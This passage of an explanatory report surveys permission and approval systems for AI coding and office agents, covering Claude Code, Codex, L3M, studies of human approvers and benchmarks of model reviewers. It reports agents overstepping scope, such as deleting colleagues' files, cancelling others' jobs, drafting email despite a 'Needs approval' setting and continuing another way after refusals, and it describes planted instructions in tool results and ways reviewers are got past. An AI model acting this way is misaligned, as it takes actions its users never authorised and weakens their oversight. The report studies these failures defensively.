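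Some refusals are harder to override. According to Anthropic, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In every mode, allow rules cannot approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the home folder or the root of the disk. In the terminal, auto mode prompts the user about such a command and denies it if there is no answer within two minutes.

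Even these limits depend on the machine's setup. Anthropic documents a variable, intended for isolated environments with disposable contents, that switches off the deletion prompt in Bypass Permissions mode. Soldani points out that on an individual's account on an unmanaged machine, an add-on called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. A company that wants firm refusals therefore has to control the settings and add-ons as well as the rules.

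Auto mode also counts the actions it blocks, and after three in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is a sensible use of the "amount used" input, because an agent that is repeatedly blocked may be trying to work around the blocks, or the classifier may lack context about the project.

### Codex's two settings

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate settings for two choices that Claude Code's modes partly combine. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox mode limits what Codex can technically do, while the approval policy determines when it must ask before going beyond those limits. The sandbox can be read-only, allow writing in the workspace (the current project folder and temporary folders), or impose no limits. With a read-only sandbox and no approval prompts, Codex can only inspect files. With workspace writing and prompts on request, it can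 edit files and run commands in the workspace without asking, but it asks before using the network or writing elsewhere.

Until August 2026, Codex also had an approval policy called "untrusted", which asked before running commands that could change something, even inside the sandbox. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that version 0.149.0 removed it, and *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) found that the next release would not start with the old setting. The replacement asks only when Codex needs to go beyond the sandbox. Teams that still want a prompt before an action such as uploading code have to write a rule for that command.

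Within the workspace, the location of an action matters more than whether it can be undone. Reversibility affects the starting level that Codex recommends, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives as write access to the workspace for folders under version control and read-only access for other folders. The sandbox also makes the folder's version history read-only by default, so that a stray command cannot destroy the record needed to undo changes.

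Codex follows a different rule for actions through connected apps. It always asks before using a tool that its developer has marked as destructive, even if the tool is also marked as read-only. This applies the strictest-match principle again, but it relies on developers to label their tools correctly. Users can have an automatic reviewer handle approval requests instead, sorting them by risk. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them, high-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical ones.

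When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, its network access depends on the destination. Codex can reach expected sites, needs approval for unfamiliar ones and can't reach blocked ones. An office assistant could apply the same three levels to email recipients.

According to Vaughan, Codex also corrected its Linux and Windows sandboxes in version 0.150.0 so that they block a path when they can't tell whether the policy covers it. Earlier versions let the agent open it. Some automated jobs had relied on the old behaviour without anyone noticing, and Vaughan warns that these may now fail with permission errors.

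### L3M's tiers

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Amazon that calculates a tool's level from what the tool can do. Each kind of effect, such as writing files or using the network, has a declared undo guarantee, and a tool gets the weakest guarantee among its effects.

| Weakest guarantee | Tier |
|---|---|
| The tool changes nothing | Jail |
| The system can restore what was there | Tame |
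| The system can restore the agent's own state, but others may have seen the effect | Feral |
| Nobody can undo the effect | Wild |

A tool that reads a file and then posts it on a website is therefore wild, even if reading the file is harmless. Developers can declare a tool less recoverable than its effects imply, but the system will not start if they declare it more recoverable. This makes the labels harder to get wrong than MCP's hints, although people still declare the guarantee for each kind of effect.

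The exception is for tools whose every effect is limited in reach by a capability token, which the agent must hold to act. Such a tool becomes tame even when nobody can undo what it does. Uploading code and fetching web pages are tame because the token specifies the permitted repositories and sites. Eisenach and colleagues reason that a person already approved the reach when setting up the token. With this exception, none of the principal effects in their table remain in the feral tier.

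By the same logic, an email tool whose token named only Alice would be tame, and the assistant could write to her without review. The employee would have one fewer prompt to answer, but the assistant could also send Alice the bank details. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the destination doesn't make every disclosure to it acceptable. The table's sensitivity row therefore still has to be considered when the token settles the destination row.

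L3M is stricter than Claude Code about reading. A tool that can read outside the agent's own folders is wild, so L3M reviews every call to it under the default settings. L3M is also stricter than Codex about commands. It reviews every shell command, even in a sandbox with no network, whereas Codex runs routine commands inside its sandbox without asking. A computer-checked proof shows that L3M's default settings never skip the review of a tool whose effects cannot be undone and are not limited by a token.

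A review in L3M starts with a second model, which can judge the call safe or suggest a safer way to do the same work. For example, if an agent tries to search files with a shell command, the reviewer may suggest a built-in search tool that needs no review. A person has to decide only if the agent persists with a call that the reviewer still does not judge safe after considering the agent's justification. If nobody is available to decide, the system rejects the call by default.

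### What a stricter rule would have caught

Waghmare and Sufi tested several rules on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,046 from the AgentDojo benchmark and 1,112 from a benchmark of conversational agents. For each rule, they worked out at which calls the agent would have stopped to ask for permission. The runs included 949 with a planted malicious instruction, and the attack succeeded in 47 of these. They could identify the responsible action in 29 of the 47.

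The simplest rule required approval for any action that writes and allowed any action that reads. Another required approval only for high-severity actions. The third, their own session guard, tracks what the agent has done so far. Once the agent has read any data, the guard reclassifies as R4 every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list, which was empty in this test.

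| Rule | Harmful actions stopped (of 29) | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard, with web reads as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Treat every web visit as R4 | 29 | 1,911 |

The session guard stopped 11 more harmful actions than the rule about writes, but it also produced nine more prompts. It stopped all 11 because it treated web reads as a way for data to leak, since the address of a fetched page can carry a secret to whoever runs the site. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reads, the guard stopped only 18 harmful actions.

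Tracking the session added little in these recordings. Treating every web visit as R4 from the start also stopped all 29 actions and caused only seven more prompts than the guard did. The difference might be larger for agents that browse a lot before they open anything private, but this dataset gives little evidence either way.

The guard also didn't reduce the number of interruptions. It would have prompted the user on roughly 22% of the calls in harmless runs, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a prompt. Saving a copy of each file before the agent added to it, which moves those edits into R1, removed only one prompt from the harmless runs. Most of the prompts evidently concerned actions that a saved copy couldn't make safe.

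Nobody stopped these agents, so the counts show where a rule would have required approval, not what would have happened next. A person might have approved the harmful call, or the agent might have tried another route after a refusal. The recordings come from a single model that is now old, and Waghmare and Sufi chose how to map the benchmark's tools to their classes. The finding about web reads is still worth acting on because it depends on what a web request can carry, not on which model sends it.

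### When recoverable actions are serious

As Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge, their classes don't measure harm, so a rule based only on recovery can interrupt people over trivial actions and let serious ones run. An agent can't unsend an email that confirms a lunch date, but hardly anyone would mind a mistake in it. If an agent switches off an online shop's payment service, somebody can switch it back on, but the shop loses sales in the meantime.

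Asking only about severe actions doesn't work well either. That rule caused the fewest prompts in the replay but missed 20 of the 29 harmful actions. The software can rate an action as minor even when it is what an attacker wants.

Claude Code's default rules treat some recoverable actions as serious. Anthropic has the classifier block an agent from switching a feature on or off in a live product because customers may be using the feature, even though someone could reverse the change in seconds. The classifier normally allows an ordinary upload to the project's own repository, although colleagues may see the new code immediately.

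To compare sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic used a single scale that mixes the two properties. A model graded each session from 0, for a fully reversible change in the local workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7. The combined score is good enough for comparing past sessions, but choosing a precaution before an action runs requires knowing which property makes the action serious. If the deletion is serious because no backup exists, the software can make one first. If it is serious because customers depend on the rows, a backup helps only partly, and the agent may need to wait until a person has checked the request.

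It is also harder to tell in advance how much harm an action will do than who will receive an email. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic notes that the job could have belonged to someone else. The agent's own estimate of the harm would have been unreliable, because the agent did not know whose job it was.

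Claude Code's default rules block a forced deletion if its target is a variable and the conversation doesn't show what the variable contains. The agent can try again with the exact path written out, and the classifier can then assess what the command would delete.

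## How well people decide when asked for approval

A rule that asks the user for approval only works if the user reads the request and refuses the bad ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that they decide badly, because most prompts concern routine commands. If 3% of the requests were bad and users refused exactly those, their decisions would be perfect. Measuring how many dangerous requests people miss requires a test that deliberately includes some.

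### One dangerous prompt among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

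Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have checked commands less carefully than a developer with months of work at risk would. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. The figures therefore compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in an announcement explaining why it was making auto mode the default. For these reasons, the general finding that most people approved is more reliable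 than the exact percentage.

People did better in an experiment with no such commercial interest. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Those who saw only a short description of each action refused 45% of the unsafe ones. But half of the requests were unsafe, which gave people a good reason to keep reading. Someone supervising a coding agent may go days without seeing a dangerous command, and is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers.

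Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, since a Python script can also delete files or send data. An employee who lets the office assistant run any Python script so that it can tidy a spreadsheet has also let it email that spreadsheet to a stranger. Auto mode ignores rules this broad, but the other modes still apply them.

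Developers report the same habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these are self-reports, people are probably less careful in practice than the figures suggest.

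However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People seem able to pay attention to a few requests that stand out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

### Standing rules and the answer "ask"

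People can avoid repeated decisions by setting rules in advance, while they have time to think. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks the participant had assigned and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

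One group approved or denied each action. For the second group, an automatic reviewer allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
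|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automatic review. The second difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The automatic reviewer also referred all seven overreach actions to participants, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a model blocks overreach by itself.

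The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". Participants were therefore asked about most of the overreach actions, and they approved two thirds of those requests. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It isn't clear why this group said yes so often. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the prompts went to the more permissive participants. That explains at most part of the gap, because even with the automatic decisions included, 60% of overreach went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% when people decided on everything. Participants may have assumed that a request that had passed their own rules was probably fine, though the study did not test this.

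Some of these approvals may also have been sensible. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few would mind. Reading private messages is harder to excuse, and participants with standing rules approved it in 17 of 23 prompts, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that approved each action. The day was simulated, with no real money or messages involved. The four categories were also so broad that the rule "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the task required.

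Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor way to test a permission system. Yan suggests an interface should warn people how many decisions an "ask" rule will leave to them. It could also propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new recipients.

### What current systems offer

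Commercial agents mostly make users choose between answering many prompts and trusting a reviewer they can't inspect. Michael and Roesner found this when they tried Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve any in advance. Under the setting "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking, and when questioned, it replied that it had inferred permission from the request. Claude Cowork offered no way to withdraw access to a folder from an old session. Codex was more transparent about its automatic reviewer, which had its own setting and was off by default, but users could not turn it on for only some tools.

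The 21 research systems in the survey are designed mainly to save the user effort, state policies precisely, and enforce them without relying on a model's judgement. Eleven write policies in a formal language that leaves little room for ambiguity, and 12 enforce them without a model's judgement, but none fully achieves all three aims. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Commercial agents generally do better. Being able to change a permission matters because people often discover that it was too broad only after the agent has used it.

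### Predicting the answer

If people's choices are consistent, software could learn them and ask less often. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with which tools. They then built a program to predict those decisions. It combines a language model that reads the user's earlier decisions with a method common in film recommendations, which uses the decisions of people who have made similar choices.

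The program predicted 85.1% of users' decisions correctly, but it would have granted 15.2% of the requests that users wanted to refuse. When it decided only the requests where its confidence was high, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but users had to decide 74.1% of requests themselves. For a new user with no history, accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below the 69% that approving every request would have achieved. With the user's answers from one to four earlier tasks, accuracy rose to 77.7%.

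These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Wu and colleagues trained and tested the program only on "always share" and "never share" answers, although more than half of all answers applied to a single occasion. People who want the assistant to ask again next time are presumably the hardest to predict.

A program that learns from people's decisions can also learn their mistakes. All but 3% of the participants shared something that a task did not need. When the assistant requested unnecessary data, participants shared it 78.2% of the time if they believed it was necessary and about 38% of the time if they recognised that it wasn't. The problem would be worse for a program that learned from people's answers to Claude Code's prompts, because it could match 97% of past decisions by always approving. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline,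 and shouldn't count by themselves as evidence of what the user wants.

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a platform for comparing ways to involve users, and tested six permission assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. They found that users' answers could greatly improve security and that help from a model could make deciding less tiring, but no design was best everywhere. One assistant turns a single decision into a general rule. According to Yan, the tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. For example, the software might turn approval to email Alice one report into permission to send her any email.

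Some decisions depend on facts that neither a rule nor a prediction can supply. Brigham and colleagues give the example of someone who writes to ask for the details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user knows whether the sender is a relative.

### What a useful prompt shows

The content of a prompt considerably affects how well people decide. Hossain and colleagues gave each volunteer one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people and 240 decisions for each kind.

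| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

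In one scenario, the user has allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor `report.csv`, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the file contains raw invoice rows. The fourth prompt states what the file contains and quotes the user's restriction, but the reviewer still has to decide whether sending the file would break it.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final step only reorganised the facts, and its benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Better prompts also took about twice as long to answer, so software can't show them for every trivial edit without bringing back the fatigue. Even with the best prompt, people still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

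In the supplier report example, the prompt "Send the report to Alice?" gives the employee almost no new information. A better prompt would show Alice's full address, the version attached and a warning that it includes bank details copied from the supplier records. The software should take these facts from its own record of the tool calls, because an assistant that has followed a planted instruction may describe the attachment wrongly. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether and how the action can be undone.

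It can also be unclear what a refusal covers. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. A prompt could let the user choose between refusing one command and refusing anything that uses the same data.

### Approving plans or steps

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of individual requests, so they evidently give plans more thought. But a developer who rejects a plan may want a different design and may not have looked for dangerous steps.

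Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners and found that plan review can also turn into a formality. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or skipped them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the result or inspect the code later. That is reasonable for code in a private folder, but not for sending an email, which usually can't be undone. Felder and colleagues also cite a deployment of another coding system in which engineers approved 82% of plans.

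One tool breaks a plan into parts, shows the assumptions behind it and lets developers edit it directly. In a trial, 16 developers reported more control with it than with the ordinary planning modes of Claude Code and Codex, and spent longer reviewing. The trial measured how they revised software plans, so it can't show whether they would have noticed a dangerous step.

Approving a plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, in which the agents often departed from the plans they were given. Software therefore still has to check each tool call against a grant based on the plan.

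None of these studies measured whether people catch more dangerous actions when they review a plan than when they answer separate prompts. Using both seems best, as long as there are few prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The employee could approve a plan that names the supplier records, the reviewing agent and Alice, then answer one prompt just before the email goes out, when the software can show what the finished report contains.

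## How well a model decides in the person's place

In auto mode, Claude Code sends a second model most of the permission requests that a person would otherwise have to answer. Codex and Qwen Code, the coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, have similar reviewers. A reviewer's miss rate is the share of dangerous or out-of-scope actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of permitted actions it stops. Neither rate alone shows how well a reviewer works, since one that blocked every action would have a miss rate of zero and a false-block rate of 100%.

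### What Claude Code's reviewer reads

Before a tool call runs, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the pending one. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the tool results from what the reviewer sees.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer because the agent could use them to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by asserting that the user approved the action earlier. It withholds tool results because planted instructions arrive in them, so a reviewer that never reads them is harder to trick. If a file tells the agent to post the project's passwords to a website and the agent tries to, the reviewer can object to the posting without having read the file.

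The reviewer did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and tool results, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read. It missed the fewest when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, a reviewer that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the agent found the job in a list or invented its number. Anthropic has since restored some of the missing information. According to its current documentation, the reviewer also reads the project's standing instructions, and Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

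### Two stages

The reviewer first answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most calls pass and run immediately. If the reviewer flags a call, it rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding.

The reviewer is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission to act. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has to judge what the script does.

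After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task without working around the block. The task continues, so a false block often means only that the agent has to try again. The user can also open a list of recent blocks and approve an action for a retry. If the reviewer returns no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

Anthropic's early 2026 tests show what the second stage gains and loses.

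| Test | Sample | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False blocks on real calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release calls that the first one flagged, so it reduces false blocks but increases misses. Without it, an agent making a hundred ordinary calls would have eight or nine of them falsely blocked, which few users would tolerate.

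The 17% is a rough figure because it represents only about nine of the 52 actions. Anthropic took those 52 from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

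### The August results

The figures looked better by August. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the reviewer allowed. The reviewer's block rate stayed the same as sessions went on.

Anthropic had a model grade flagged real sessions for harm. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the graded sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

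OpenAI reports similar results for Codex. Its reviewer handles only requests to go beyond the sandbox, and it does read tool results. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer, which approved 713 of them. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

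Adversarial testers have found ways to get past both companies' reviewers. Anthropic's changes after one such exercise cut misses from 12% to 7%, but neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee.

### Whose files the agent may touch

The company figures mostly cover actions that look dangerous, such as leaking a password, but a command that looks routine can also affect the wrong person's work.

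*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on this second problem in April. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, covers four chores: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each chore comes in 32 versions, which vary in how explicit the request is, how many items it might cover and how much is at stake. An answer key lists the items the agent may change in each of the 128 tasks. When the user wants "my stale job for ticket 4812" cancelled, the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`.

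Auto mode let through 115 of 142 out-of-scope actions (81.0%). Some were file edits that never reach the reviewer, but of the 91 actions it did review, it still let through 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of 69 permitted actions. It seemed to respond more to how drastic a command looked than to whose property the command affected. In high-stakes environments, it let through fewer out-of-scope actions (74.7%, compared with 88.1% elsewhere) but blocked more permitted ones (34.8%, compared with 9.2%). Ji and colleagues say their workload is too different from Anthropic's for these results to contradict Anthropic's 17% figure.

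In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

| Product | Out-of-scope actions let through | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

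Codex and Qwen Code blocked permitted actions more often than out-of-scope ones. Claude Code did slightly better, blocking 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the permitted ones, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance. On these tasks, a block was a very poor indicator of whether an action was in scope.

The table is a poor basis for ranking the products because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions. The decisions also vary between runs. When the researchers resubmitted Claude Code's 24 out-of-scope actions, its reviewer missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

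### Rules the reviewer could not read

Much of the gap between these results and the companies' own comes from missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results, although Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each prompt. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The key permits only the user's own files, but the agent picks a colleague's and the reviewer approves.

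It would be unfair to blame all these misses on bad judgement, because a stranger reading the same request would not have known what to do either. But real users also leave limits unstated, and agents tend to guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a benchmark of vague requests to coding agents, reports that 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

Replacing the reviewer with a more capable model from the same company didn't help. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions from another benchmark, up from 23.

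Yang and colleagues tested nine models with the same review procedure and found that giving them more information did not lower the overall miss rate. It was 58% with the usual inputs, 62% with tool results added, and 59% with each item's owner and status added as well. A model that knows a file belongs to a colleague still can't tell from that whether the user meant to include it.

### Stating the scope

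The researchers then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request. One statement limited deletion to files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to the software's "auth" component. The reviewers judged the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Misses before | Misses after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
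| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of reviewer error fell here, whereas making a reviewer stricter usually reduces one kind and increases the other. The agents improved even more. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, so the reviewers had none to catch.

These results are close to a best case, because Yang and colleagues derived the statements from the answer key. An employee writing one from memory would probably forget something, and the study didn't test incomplete or mistaken statements.

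Tool results helped reviewers once the rules were explicit. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result. In the common procedure, reviewers with a stated scope but no tool results missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% when the results were added. Claude Code's protection against planted instructions, which withholds tool results from the reviewer, therefore makes some out-of-scope actions harder to catch. A reasonable compromise would be for trusted software to look up the owner and pass on only that fact, much as Claude Code already does with unsaved work.

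Precise wording also helps with general rules, such as a ban on reading passwords. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models that return a probability for each rule instead of writing text. Adding examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover improved detection for all 23 models and reduced false alarms for 21. With the examples, one model, Jev 1.14, detected 98.2% of rule violations, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. Beno's company sells this kind of check, and the tool calls were synthetic, but the effect is in the same direction as the one Yang and colleagues found.

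If the request is to send the supplier report "to our partner firm", a reviewer can't tell whether Alice's colleague Bob is an acceptable recipient. If the request names Alice, the reviewer can check the recipient against it.

### Running the command before deciding

A stated scope doesn't reveal what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, imagine a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows instructions stored in the project's Makefile. The same command deletes the build folder in one project and the source code and its history in another.

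Their system, Caper, tries the command out first:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with no network access.
2. It runs the command there, records the effects and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys.
4. A reviewer model compares the report with the user's request.
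5. If the reviewer allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The researchers built 102 tasks in which a project's own tool damages a file, though nothing in the command shows that it will. Each task also has a harmless version with the same request and command.

| What the reviewer had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
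|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The reviewer prevented slightly more harm when it predicted an action's effects than when it observed them in a trial run. But prediction left it so unsure that it still blocked most of the matching harmless actions. The trial run mainly gave the reviewer grounds to approve actions.

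Inside Claude Code, replacing the built-in reviewer with Caper cut the rate of harmful outcomes on these tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, an existing benchmark of 682 tasks, the rate fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both reviewers ran on the same OpenAI model, so the comparison is a fair test of Caper's approach but doesn't show how auto mode performs with Anthropic's model. Wu and colleagues designed the first set of tasks around hidden effects, so the SABER result probably better indicates how Caper would perform on other work.

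A program could behave well during the trial and do damage later, and neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to Caper. Some actions can't have a trial run. Caper could show that a formatting script had changed a price in the supplier report, but it couldn't send Alice the email and then take it back. A trial also doesn't supply missing rules. It may reveal that a command deletes a colleague's files, but the reviewer still has to know whether the user allows that.

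### Whether a model's judgement can confer authority

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes Codex's reviewer as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". A model answers the agent's approval requests in the person's place, but the agent's standing limits stay the same. A person answering such a request can either confirm that the action is part of what they asked for or decide to allow something new. A model can try to confirm that the action is part of what the person asked for by reading their original request. It can't authorize anything new, because it has no rights of its own over the employee's files or the company's prices.

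In practice, Codex's reviewer sometimes treats low risk as a substitute for permission, even after correctly identifying that permission is missing. In one of the runs with a stated scope, it rated the user's authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk. In explaining 15 of the 16 approvals, the reviewer mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

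One defence is that the user delegated this discretion by switching the reviewer on. People often delegate to assistants this way, and an employee might sensibly let an agent make small, reversible changes without asking. The delegated authority still comes from the employee, who should be able to see its limits and withdraw it, and it can't exceed the employee's own. If the company forbids sending its prices to other firms, the employee has no authority to let a model decide whether to send them.

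Claude Code's reviewer relies heavily on the user's words. In tests for *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much privilege agent defences leave open, auto mode allowed every call when the instruction for it appeared in the user's input. The user's input is the right place to look for authority, but relying on it makes it important that nobody else can write to it.

Models often misapply permissions even when they are shown the relevant ones. *SudoBench* (2026) gives models pairs of requests, one authorised and one not, and counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both right. On confused deputy cases, listing the permissions raised the average score from 4.9% to 51.8%. In some of the remaining errors, models refused authorised requests because the data looked sensitive. These models were acting as agents, not as dedicated reviewers, but ordinary code can compare a request with a list of permissions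 exactly.

A model is more useful when the wording of a grant needs interpreting, such as deciding whether "the report" means the draft or the reviewed version. Its "yes" should then count as evidence that the grant covers the action. If the grant doesn't address the action, the reviewer should block it or have the agent ask a specific question, such as "Only your own files?". Yang and colleagues also recommend asking when the scope is unclear, though they didn't measure how often this would interrupt people.

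A model needs less justification to refuse an action than to approve one, because refusing doesn't require any authority over the files. Codex lets a user approve a denied action for one retry, but the retry goes back to the reviewer. The reviewer can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

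## Where on the computer a permission is enforced

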